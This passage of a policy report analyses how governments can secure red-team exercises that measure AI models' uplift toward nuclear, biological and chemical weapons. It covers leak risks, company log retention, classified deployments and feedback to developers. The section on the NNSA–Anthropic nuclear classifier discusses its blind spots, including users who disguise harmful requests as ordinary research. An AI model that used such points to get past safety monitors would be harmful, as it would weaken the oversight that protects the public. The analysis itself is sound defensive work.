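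Colleagues may notice such changes before an investigator does. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or co-worker, but their organisations ignored the signs. Organisers will probably receive more reports if they promise that an honest report will not automatically end someone's career. A government that removes anyone who seeks psychiatric help may discourage its experts from seeking it.

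Strict vetting also makes the exercise less informative. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* cites recruitment and statistical power as known difficulties of uplift trials, and a clearance requirement worsens both. The people who pass may have trained at the same few laboratories and approach problems in similar ways. A foreign program would not use American clearance rules to choose its staff, so if those rules exclude many of the people best at working with AI, the exercise will understate what such a program could do.

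In a small trial, one participant can account for most of a group's score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned a biological attack with either the Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total of 66. If a background check had excluded that person, the total would have been about 10. The report acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant.

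Cutting the number of readers is usually better than cutting the number of participants. Suppose an exercise has 24 participants, half of them using AI, and 109 readers. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 12.5%. Halving the number of participants lowers it only to 11.4%, and raises the standard error of the measured uplift from 0.41 to 0.58 standard deviations. Cutting the readers to 20 lowers the chance of a leak to 4.3% and does not affect the measurement. Participants know more than readers, so the advantage of cutting readers is smaller once harm is included. Having fewer readers also leaves fewer people who might spot a mistake in the report.

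### Need to know and separate teams

Need-to-know rules limit what each person can reveal, but only if someone enforces them. The CIA contractor arrested in 2026 allegedly went far beyond his duties to obtain secrets. Computer permissions can prevent some of this, but a participant can still ask the model about another field unless the organisers restrict the questions.

Restricting participants to questions about their own field would remove some of the most important evidence. A state might use AI mainly to replace a specialist it cannot recruit, and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns this use. An exercise in which chemists may ask only about chemistry cannot measure how well AI replaces a missing specialist.

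Secrecy between offices can also hide warnings about people. Before Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two counterterrorism offices had information about his emails to a suspected terrorist. According to Bunn and Sagan, each office thought the other was monitoring him. A red cell's security officers should therefore be able to share concerns about a participant even if the teams cannot share their work.

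Organisers can divide the work so that no participant knows the whole plan. If four teams of three people each write a quarter of it, the chance that some part leaks is still about 1.2%. If each person's decision to leak were independent, the chance of a leaker in all four teams would be less than one in ten billion, but that figure is meaningless in practice because insiders sometimes conspire. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of insider crimes involved a conspiracy. Somebody also has to put the parts together. If two people do that, the chance that one of them leaks the complete plan is about 0.2%, still a sixth of the original risk.

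Dividing the work means that 12 people produce one plan instead of several, so the organisers have much less to compare. The teams also can't criticise each other's ideas, as the isolated Livermore designers could. This approach is therefore most useful when officials care about individual steps.

### Secrecy agreements and exit briefings

A secrecy agreement specifies what people must protect and makes it easier to punish them if they do not. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants agreed not to share the confidential test questions outside the study. Such a promise works well for a list of questions but is harder to apply to an idea that a participant put together from published papers and might have had anyway. A broad agreement could also put off university scientists, who may not want a government reviewing their publications for the rest of their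 careers. Losing them would make the group more uniform again.

Exit briefings cost little and do not affect the exercise's result. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025) advises agencies to brief departing staff out of sensitive programs, remind them that the duty to protect information never ends, and explain any review of what they publish. It also recommends offering them financial and mental health support. Such support is sensible because 92% of the cases in the sabotage study followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute.

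The center also tells employers to leave no "gray areas" about what is sensitive. That advice is difficult to follow for a red cell, because a precise list of the exercise's most dangerous findings would show everyone which parts to remember and reveal one team's discoveries to another. It would be safer to discuss each person's own work with them separately and give them nothing to take home. Participants also need someone to call when a new job or paper comes close to what they did in the exercise. That may happen 20 years later, so the office that takes the call must still have the classification guide and somebody who understands it.

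## Leakage through model logs and computer systems

Computers can keep every word that participants write in an exercise, often in places the participants do not know about. A government might lock the finished plans in a safe while transcripts showing how each team arrived at its plan stay on machines belonging to several companies.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose a participant asks an online commercial model one question about a weapon. The first copy of the question is on the participant's own machine, where the application may save the conversation, an AI agent may leave drafts in its working folder, and a backup program may copy that folder overnight.

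The question then goes to the company that runs the model. OpenAI publicly describes what it stores when businesses connect their software to its models through an API (application programming interface). By default, it keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and these may include prompts, answers and the labels that automatic classifiers gave them. It also stores whatever a feature needs to work. One of its main services keeps answers for at least 30 days unless the customer changes the setting, and uploaded files normally stay until the customer deletes them. The company may also hold an encrypted cache of the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours.

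If the model uses an outside service, another company receives part of the conversation and applies its own retention rules. Even short search queries, taken together, could show what a team was looking for and in what order. Such a record would closely resemble the reading list that Livermore classified.

A monitor that flags the conversation may send it to a person. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations with its most capable models, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These are sensible privacy controls, but reviewers approved by a company don't necessarily have security clearances, and they could remember a weapon plan after reading it.

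Participants can also create copies unintentionally. Anthropic keeps the data attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating for five years, about 60 times as long as it keeps an ordinary API conversation, so someone who rates answers out of habit might preserve the best ones. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not delete a file the user saved separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

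Backups may keep copies for a time after the main system deletes its own. The company may also add the conversation to its training data for new models if the user's settings or contract allow it.

### How long companies keep flagged conversations

Companies' monitors look for discussions of weapons, so an exercise would trigger them far more often than ordinary work does. The table compares the rules for business customers in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* with those OpenAI publishes.

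| Data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, longer in some features |
| Flagged conversations | Up to 2 years | Longer than 30 days if "reasonably necessary" to prevent harm, with no stated limit |
| Classifier results | Up to 7 years for flagged conversations | In the abuse logs, on the same terms |

Companies may keep more dangerous-looking transcripts for longer, with good reason, since some misuse becomes visible only when they compare many requests. Their systems cannot easily distinguish a red cell from the weapons program it is imitating, so organisers would need to negotiate different retention terms in advance.

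One option is zero data retention, under which a company promises not to store prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI offers this to business customers it approves, but can withdraw it for a particular customer and model. In some cases, it may then keep the conversations its classifiers flag and let staff read them.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has normally required at least 30 days of data retention for its Mythos and Fable models, including when customers use them through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception for some Fable users. The company is also introducing a system that can store the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

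OpenAI has developed a similar approach, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that automated systems will look for patterns across a customer's conversations and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The conversations remain in the customer's storage, so someone still has to guard them. An alert contains no plan, but a series of alerts from one government office could reveal that the office was running an exercise and perhaps which kind of weapon it was studying.

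### A court order to keep deleted chats

A company may also have to keep data that it promised to delete. The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, including those that users had deleted.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without an order. Wang then ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for their deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

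The order covered most individual ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that it did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because there was no data to preserve. Organisers who ran an exercise through the ordinary API in mid-May 2025 could reasonably have expected their transcripts to be deleted in June. Instead, OpenAI would have moved the transcripts to a separate store of data that users had wanted to delete.

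OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement with the news outlets. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported that Wang formally lifted the order on October 9. OpenAI still had to preserve data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts.

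Some logs then left OpenAI's sole control. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring the company to give the news organisations 20 million anonymised conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported.

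Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists three safeguards that Wang relied on for the 20 million conversations: a smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting how the parties could use them. The sample came from tens of billions of logs, so if OpenAI drew it at random, any one conversation had at most about a one in 500 chance of being included. Removing identifying details would do little to make a weapon plan safer, since a thief wants the method and may not care who wrote it. The government could try to block disclosure by claiming the material was a state secret, but it would first have to know that the company still had it.

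### Three places to run the model

The public service described so far is the easiest to set up, but it leaves the most copies with other people. It is unsuitable for a real nuclear task because a detailed answer could be Restricted Data as soon as the model wrote it.

A private deployment runs the model in an account that the customer rents from a cloud provider. Anthropic says that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. This reduces the number of companies that hold the transcripts and gives the customer more control over access. But the cloud provider still runs the machines, and the developer's retention rules still apply. A private deployment is a reasonable choice for a benign proxy task.

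The government can run a copy of the model on an isolated classified network, which has no ordinary connection to the internet and which only cleared people can use. The prompts and answers can then stay on that network, and officials can monitor the exercise themselves without sending logs to the developer.

Isolation can make the test less realistic. A foreign program could let its model search the live internet, but participants on an isolated network can search only what the organisers have brought in. The organisers give the team a head start if they choose those documents too carefully, and the exercise will understate what the model can do if they leave out useful ones. The government may also need time to approve each new model, so it may test one that other countries have already replaced.

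### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

The main public example of an isolated test is the National Nuclear Security Administration's work with Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces Anthropic's early access to classified work partly to a 2013 partnership between the intelligence agencies and Amazon, which opened the way for classified material in Amazon's cloud. Anthropic later used its own partnership with Amazon to prepare Claude for government use.

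The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. In November, Axios reported that the agency would also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had introduced in June, in a pilot program running until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) divided the work in a way that limited what each had to reveal. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) explains that government staff did the red teaming because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive. Anthropic shared its methods for identifying and reducing risks from other kinds of weapons, and NNSA adapted them. Anthropic could therefore help design the tests without seeing the secret answers. Axios' *Anthropic,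 DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the partners had spent more than a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.

The public accounts do not make clear where NNSA kept the transcripts, who could read them, how long it planned to keep them or what kind of approval the system had. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud built with Amazon for Secret Restricted Data. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes a spokesperson calling it the first cloud environment with "enterprise authorization" for that type of data. The 2024 tests may have run under a narrower authorisation, or the testers may have avoided some material.

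### What isolation leaves unsolved

An isolated network can still have weaknesses. In Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official said the model had found vulnerabilities within hours during a test, though this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly.

The results also have to leave the network to improve a public model. NNSA eventually gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it had written at a classification level the company could receive. Any such transfer needs a careful reviewer, because a file that leaves the network by mistake may be impossible to retrieve.

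People inside the network can also leak the transcripts. The model can undermine need-to-know restrictions, because an AI agent with access to a shared folder might retrieve another team's plan while answering an innocent question. The organisers need to restrict the model's access as well as the users'.

Isolation also encourages an agency to keep the plans, corrections and scores all in one place. Whether splitting up the archive is safer depends on how the organisers do it. Splitting it by team could make matters worse, because a hostile program may need only one good plan. Suppose five teams have each written a complete plan, and any storage system has a 2% chance of a breach. If one system holds everything, there is a 2% chance that all five plans leak. If each plan has its own system and the breaches are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is 9.6%.

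The plans would be better stored on a separate system from the graders' corrections and scores. A thief who breached one system would then get either ungraded plans or comments that were hard to follow without them. This works only if the graders do not copy long passages of the plans into their comments and the two systems do not share an administrator.

### Containing a spill

A spill occurs when classified information appears on a system that the government has not approved to hold it. A participant might paste part of a plan into an ordinary chatbot to improve the wording, or a company might find that its own test had produced nuclear secrets.

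Security officers usually begin by telling people to stop using the material but not to delete or forward it, since either could make the copies harder to trace. They cut off access and identify which systems and people received the information. Then they clean or destroy the storage, remind readers of their duty to protect what they saw, and estimate the damage.

Removing sensitive exercise data is fairly simple when it is all on one laptop, which an officer can confiscate. Cloud providers often keep several copies of a file on different machines, and may store many customers' data on the same disk, so an officer cannot shred that disk without affecting the other customers. Deletion may at first remove only the entry that points to the data, and the system overwrites the contents later. Backups, search indexes and error reports may have their own deletion schedules.

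In an invented example, one conversation leaves copies in eight places, and the clean-up has a 95% chance of succeeding in each. If the chances are independent, there is about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that at least one copy survives. The officers would also have to know about all eight places, but a participant may not remember which tools the model used.

Even searching for the copies can spread the secret, because the engineers who run the system may have no clearance, and a distinctive phrase from the plan, used as a search term, might itself be classified. Officers can ask them to search by account and time instead, though this would miss text that someone had copied to another account.

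Encryption makes containment easier if the organisers plan for it. When one key protects every copy, destroying the key makes them all unreadable, wherever they are. Anthropic lets eligible organisations manage their own encryption keys for retained data. Destroying the key does not protect text that someone has already copied in readable form.

Another problem is that a classifier may not recognise that a transcript contains a secret until weeks after the exercise. By then the company may have automatically deleted the ordinary logs, but it could keep the flagged conversations, which are more likely to contain the secret, for two years.

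### Training a model on the transcripts

Red cell transcripts would be attractive training data because they contain expert questions, a model's answers and graders' corrections. A developer could use them to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the training could also teach the model the answers.

A model trained on the transcripts may memorise passages, especially if they appear repeatedly. It may also learn a general skill without being able to repeat any transcript. Developers who used the graders' scores as a reward could train a model to write plans that experts would approve. If that model leaked, it could give a weaker state the judgement it lacked, which might be worse than the theft of any single plan.

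The companies limit this risk for business customers. OpenAI has not used API data for training since March 2023 unless the customer agrees. Individual accounts can be riskier. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep conversations for up to five years with identifying details removed, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Users can withdraw permission for future training, but their data remains in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

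A developer cannot find and delete one transcript in a model's weights as it could a file. Researchers have methods for removing information from models, but it is hard to show that nobody could recover it. The safest remedy is to retrain from a version of the model that predates the transcript's addition to the training data, which could be very expensive. Until then, the government might try to restrict the whole model.

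Training a model inside a classified network would avoid most of these problems and could reduce the shortage of expert graders. The agency would have to protect the model at least as carefully as the transcripts, and should not release it from the network just because testers had failed to extract a secret from it.

### Destroying the records or keeping them

Destroying the transcripts removes some of the most detailed evidence of what a model contributed. Officials would then have to trust the scores, although graders can disagree widely. They might also be unable to repeat the exercise, because companies retire old models and political disputes can interrupt access. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which put the company's work with NNSA in doubt.

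Destroying records can also look like a cover-up. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of destroying millions of chat histories (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*). OpenAI called the allegations false (Associated Press, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026), and in August it argued that it had not violated the preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). An agency that deleted the evidence for an alarming result could face similar accusations, and outsiders would be even less able to check its response.

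Federal law allows American agencies to destroy records only under schedules approved by the National Archives. Delaying destruction also has a security benefit, because if a suspiciously similar plan appeared abroad, investigators could compare it with the transcripts to see whether it had come from the exercise.

There is still a strong case for eventually destroying transcripts, because the hazard would long outlast most of the benefit of keeping them. An estimate of how much a 2026 model helped experts may have little effect on policy by 2030, but a workable plan could be dangerous for decades.

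A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full archive on an isolated network for a few years while a second group of cleared experts checks the grading. The agency could then seek approval to destroy all but a random sample of the transcripts, while keeping the scores and the method. If graders had misjudged ten of 200 plans, a random sample of 20 would have about a 66% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 60 about 97%. The larger sample would allow a better check of the result but leave 60 plans that someone could steal.

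## What developers can be told

An exercise may show that a model would help a weapons program, but only the developer can change the model. The government therefore has to tell the developer something, or the developer may release the model as it is. But the engineers who would make the change usually have no security clearance, and even telling them that one of the model's answers was correct could give away a secret.

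The problem is most severe for nuclear weapons. A company can hire biologists and chemists who understand a biological or chemical finding, but hiring nuclear experts does not exempt it from the born-secret rule.

### The "no comment" policy

An Energy Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations covers a closely related problem, nuclear secrets that appear in newspapers or on websites. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or expand on the classification status or technical accuracy of such information. Unauthorized publication does not declassify a secret, although officials will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough.

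The rule makes sense because public claims about nuclear weapons vary in quality and most readers cannot tell which are right. Someone who knows would reveal the answer by commenting, just as a grader would by judging a red cell's plan.

The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would let someone without authorised access find classified information, or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Reading an unmarked article is not a comment. Staff can also collect articles about nuclear weapons, but they must not make a collection of only those that contain classified information, because the selection would identify that information. The bulletin cites an older version of the regulation, but the rule in force in July 2026 is almost the same.

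A Department of Energy training briefing (2014) gives more examples. An employee may email a colleague a link to a public web page that contains a secret, but adding "Check out paragraph 3" counts as a comment. So does saying that something will not work. The briefing warns staff against joking that they hope terrorists read a certain article because the design in it was so bad, since a hostile reader would learn not to waste time on that design.

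Refusing to answer can reveal a secret too. In another of the briefing's examples, someone asks whether there are nuclear weapons in country X, then country Y, then country Z. The employee answers "No", "No" and "No comment", and the questioner learns that the weapons are in country Z. The department recommends giving the same general reply to every such question.

The policy covers information in the open literature, so it applies less clearly to a model's answer in a private test, which is unpublished. It would apply more clearly if the answer repeated a published claim. This is likely to happen often, because models learn largely from published text. Either way, a tester who confirmed a secret to an engineer without a clearance could break the criminal law on disclosing Restricted Data.

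The bulletin allows some feedback. When someone submits a document for classification review, staff may tell them the result. A developer who submitted a worrying answer through an approved route might therefore learn that it was classified, though not whether it was accurate. The department can also discuss published secrets when safety, public health or "other concerns" require it. A dangerous model could be such a concern, but the bulletin dates from 2014 and was probably written with newspapers and leaked documents in mind.

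### Five kinds of feedback

Testers can give a developer anything from a single word to the whole file.

| What the developer receives | What it reveals | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A pass or fail | Whether testers found a serious problem | Release, delay or restrict the model |
| A severity grade | How serious the problem is | Decide how much to spend on it and check whether a fix worked |
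| A list of risk indicators | What officials think a worrying conversation looks like | Build a monitor that looks for such conversations |
| Synthetic examples | Where officials draw the line in particular cases | Test the monitor and count its errors |
| Full detail for cleared staff | The secret itself, to a few people | Look for the cause and try to remove it |

A pass or fail result is the safest of these to share, but it is hard to act on. A developer who hears only that a model failed might make it refuse every question about nuclear physics, which would inconvenience students and engineers. A pass is also ambiguous, because the testers may have run out of time or lacked the skill to bring out the model's full abilities. A fail would become more hazardous if it leaked, because a hostile state would learn which model to use.

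A severity grade allows the developer to try a fix and send the model back for retesting, but repeated grades can reveal more than testers intend. If the developer removes one group of documents from the training data and the grade falls from 4 to 1, the developer learns that those documents mattered without anyone mentioning them.

Risk indicators describe suspicious conversations, so testers can write them without giving away the answers. They are useful for monitoring a service that the developer runs, but they don't help if someone steals the model's weights and runs the model elsewhere, because the developer can't monitor those conversations.

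Synthetic examples are invented conversations or questions that testers or developers label as harmful or harmless and use to measure how well a monitor works. The hazard depends on how similar the examples are. If two questions are almost identical but have different labels, the difference between them is probably important. Testers can avoid this hazard by using only clear cases, but the developer then learns little about the difficult ones.

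A developer needs full detail to investigate why the model knew something it should not have, but a cleared engineer who receives that detail cannot explain the problem to the colleagues who train the model. An instruction to delete five particular documents would point to the secret, much as the note about paragraph 3 did. The engineer could hide the five among thousands of other deletions, but the model would lose some legitimate knowledge. A small company may have no cleared staff at all, and a company with only one has nobody to check that person's judgement.

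For most nuclear findings, it would be sensible to give a severity grade to the executives who decide on release, and indicators and clear examples to the engineers who build the safeguards. The government could share full detail only when monitoring is not enough, such as for a model whose weights the company plans to publish.

### How small answers add up

The hypothetical weapons program described earlier has eight stages with four options at each, which gives 65,536 possible plans. If only one plan works, someone who could ask only whether a complete plan works would need an average of about 32,768 attempts to find it. Three answers are enough to find the right option out of four, so someone who could ask about each stage separately would need at most 24 answers, none of which would look like a weapon plan.

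Real testers would not answer questions on demand, and a real program would have more than one workable plan. But developers have good reason to keep asking, because every new version of a model needs testing. An official who answers in March may not know what a colleague said in January. Several companies may each receive part of the information, and engineers move between companies. The rules on compilation apply to accumulated feedback as well as to plans.

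AI may make it easier to interpret the collected answers that officials give developers. A White House memorandum (2024) warned that AI systems had already extracted new insights from redacted and anonymised data. An official who keeps each answer vague may therefore still reveal more than intended.

The simplest protection is to give one verdict on a large batch of answers. If a batch of 200 fails because of one answer, the developer does not know which one. This works only if testers limit resubmissions, because a developer who could repeatedly halve the batch and resubmit one half would find the answer in at most eight rounds. One office should also keep a record of everything the government has told each company and check every new reply against it. Testers should report on the same list of subjects each time, so that a missing subject does not stand out.

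The developer's fix can also reveal the secret. If a model that has always discussed a subject suddenly refuses, users may notice and wonder why. The company has then created an attention hazard by doing what the government wanted. Refusing a much wider range of questions would hide which one is sensitive but block more legitimate work. A monitor that flags conversations without changing the model's answers is less conspicuous, but it may act too late to keep the information from the user.

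### The nuclear classifier of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a monitor of this kind, which it had built with NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as energy, medicine and policy.

After a year of testing Claude, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, or risk indicators. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that could work in real time.

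NNSA could not share its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used synthetic data instead of having NNSA label real conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

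This arrangement combined two of the five kinds of feedback, indicators and examples. NNSA did not have to tell Anthropic whether anything Claude had said about nuclear weapons was correct. The labels showed Anthropic which questions worried the government, but those questions are much less hazardous than their answers.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and did not flag any of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic then began running it on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental safeguard, and planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so other developers could copy it.

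### What the 96% figure leaves out

The overall accuracy depends on how many of the test prompts are harmful. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. Those errors made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). Harmful prompts are a much smaller share of real traffic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score only 27% on this test but almost 100% on ordinary conversations.

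The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic described the number of prompts only as "hundreds". If there were 300, about 81 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 81, so the test cannot rule out an error rate that high.

Even a much lower false alarm rate could matter. In a hypothetical example, Claude has 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 harmful ones. If the classifier catches nine or ten of the harmful conversations but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it produces 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in 100 flags is correct.

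The classifier raised some false alarms after deployment. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless because it had more context. The company acknowledged that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data does not capture well.

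Conversations that the classifier misses are harder to count, because reviewers mostly look at what it has flagged. Anthropic reported one encouraging case in which its own red teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, triggered it during routine testing. But their prompts were deliberately worrying. Scientists working for a foreign weapons program would have good reason to try to look like ordinary researchers, and the published results do not measure how well the classifier would detect them.

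Anthropic also did not say whether the final scores came from new prompts or from prompts it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused them, the scores are probably too high. More fundamentally, the prompts came from NNSA's examples and NNSA checked the labels, so the test measures how well the classifier matches the government's idea of a dangerous conversation. It cannot reveal dangers the government overlooked, or how much help Claude would have given in the conversations the classifier missed.

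Outsiders cannot easily settle these questions because the indicators are not public. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's security claims for an unreleased model. Khlaaf objects that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing tools, and that withholding the model made the claims harder for experts to check. Anthropic did publish a false-positive rate for the nuclear classifier, but it did not publish a comparison with a simpler filter. That comparison would have shown how much NNSA's indicators added, and Anthropic could have published it without revealing any secrets.

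The classifier is still a useful precedent because the two organisations built and tested it while sharing few secrets. Any developer with a similar relationship to NNSA could do the same. There is much stronger evidence that the method works as a procedure than that this classifier would stop a state.

### From the 2024 memorandum to its replacement

In October 2024, the White House issued National Security Memorandum 25, which for a time set out who should test models for nuclear risks and who should speak to developers. It put the Energy Department in charge of assessing nuclear risk and told it to seek, mainly through NNSA, the ability to test models quickly. The testing facilities were to handle both classified and unclassified work, including tests that used Restricted Data. NNSA was to complete its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model, and to test the original and,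 where appropriate, modified versions.

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department the main channel for telling developers about dangerous capabilities and recommending fixes. Agencies had to send the institute their test results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. A nuclear finding could therefore pass from NNSA to the institute to the company, and might lose detail at each step. A single channel makes it easier to track what each company knows, but the institute's staff would have needed clearances and nuclear expertise to answer an engineer's follow-up questions. In practice, NNSA also dealt directly with Anthropic.

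The memorandum listed what the President should receive but had no similar list for developers. The Energy Department had to report to the President at least once a year, with a short summary of each nuclear evaluation and a recommendation on whether anyone needed to take corrective action, such as preventing the disclosure of Restricted Data.

President Trump rescinded the memorandum on June 5, 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly. The public text does not assign anyone to test models for nuclear risks, but it called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may do so. The change did not necessarily end NNSA's testing, because NNSA had started work with Anthropic six months before the 2024 memorandum.

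Two parts of the new memorandum could help developers learn more. Agencies must form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft, and the partnerships may include joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff. A company with more vetted engineers would find it easier to receive sensitive findings, although vetting does not automatically give anyone a clearance. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include testing and sharing threat intelligence. A contract dispute therefore need not cut a developer off from safety findings.

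### The 2026 testing agreements

The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Experts from across the government can take part in evaluations and provide feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

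The agreements support testing in classified environments and aim to encourage voluntary improvements to the companies' products. These goals can conflict, because a classified environment lets evaluators ask better questions but makes the results harder to share with the people who could improve the product. NIST did not describe how CAISI would turn a classified result into advice that an uncleared engineer could use.

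The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements build on earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, which covered safety assessments and research on reducing risks. Five large developers therefore have a formal relationship with CAISI. Smaller developers may have to approach the government without one. They are also less likely to have staff with security clearances, so they have more need of a well-designed unclassified summary.

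### Secret cyber tests

The government has gone further in setting up classified tests for cyber operations. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

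The order covers only cyber abilities, but the same problem arises. A developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold, and the answer is effectively pass or fail. If a developer asked about enough versions of its model, it could work out roughly where the secret threshold lies. Agencies share the fuller assessments "as appropriate", which leaves them free to say very little.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order spreads the work of developing the benchmark across several agencies, so the director has less control than this suggests. But the director makes the final designation, and a developer who disagrees with it has no independent expert to turn to.

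The federation proposes giving the assessment to government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The idea would suit nuclear tests too. A cleared assessor could examine the evidence and tell a developer that a verdict was sound without explaining why. But because the government would fund the assessors, they would be more independent of the companies than of the agencies whose work they checked. Using them would also increase the number of people who know the secrets.

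Developers depend less on official verdicts in cyber operations than in nuclear matters because they can run informative cyber tests themselves. Anthropic names several in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations. A company that fails a secret cyber test can look for the weakness with its own tools, but it has far fewer lawful ways to do so after failing a secret nuclear test.

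### Nuclear results in system cards

Companies can include some nuclear results in a system card, the document that describes a new model and its safety tests, without help from the government. For its o1 model, released in 2024, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects to question a version not trained to refuse. It also used 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and related subjects, on which the finished model beat the older GPT-4o by 20%. OpenAI said another set of 87 questions required expert and tacit knowledge.

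Multiple-choice tests can show that a new model knows more than an old one. They are weaker evidence of how much a model would help a weapons program, because the right answer is among the choices, while a program's scientists have to find it themselves.

The layout of a recent system card shows the difference between nuclear and biological testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, covers radiological and nuclear risks in less than a page. The biological evaluations begin on the same page and continue for about 12 more, with separate sections on virology tasks, uplift trials and red teaming by experts. Anthropic can design, run and explain most of the biological tests itself, but for nuclear risks it relies on a partner whose questions and answers are secret.

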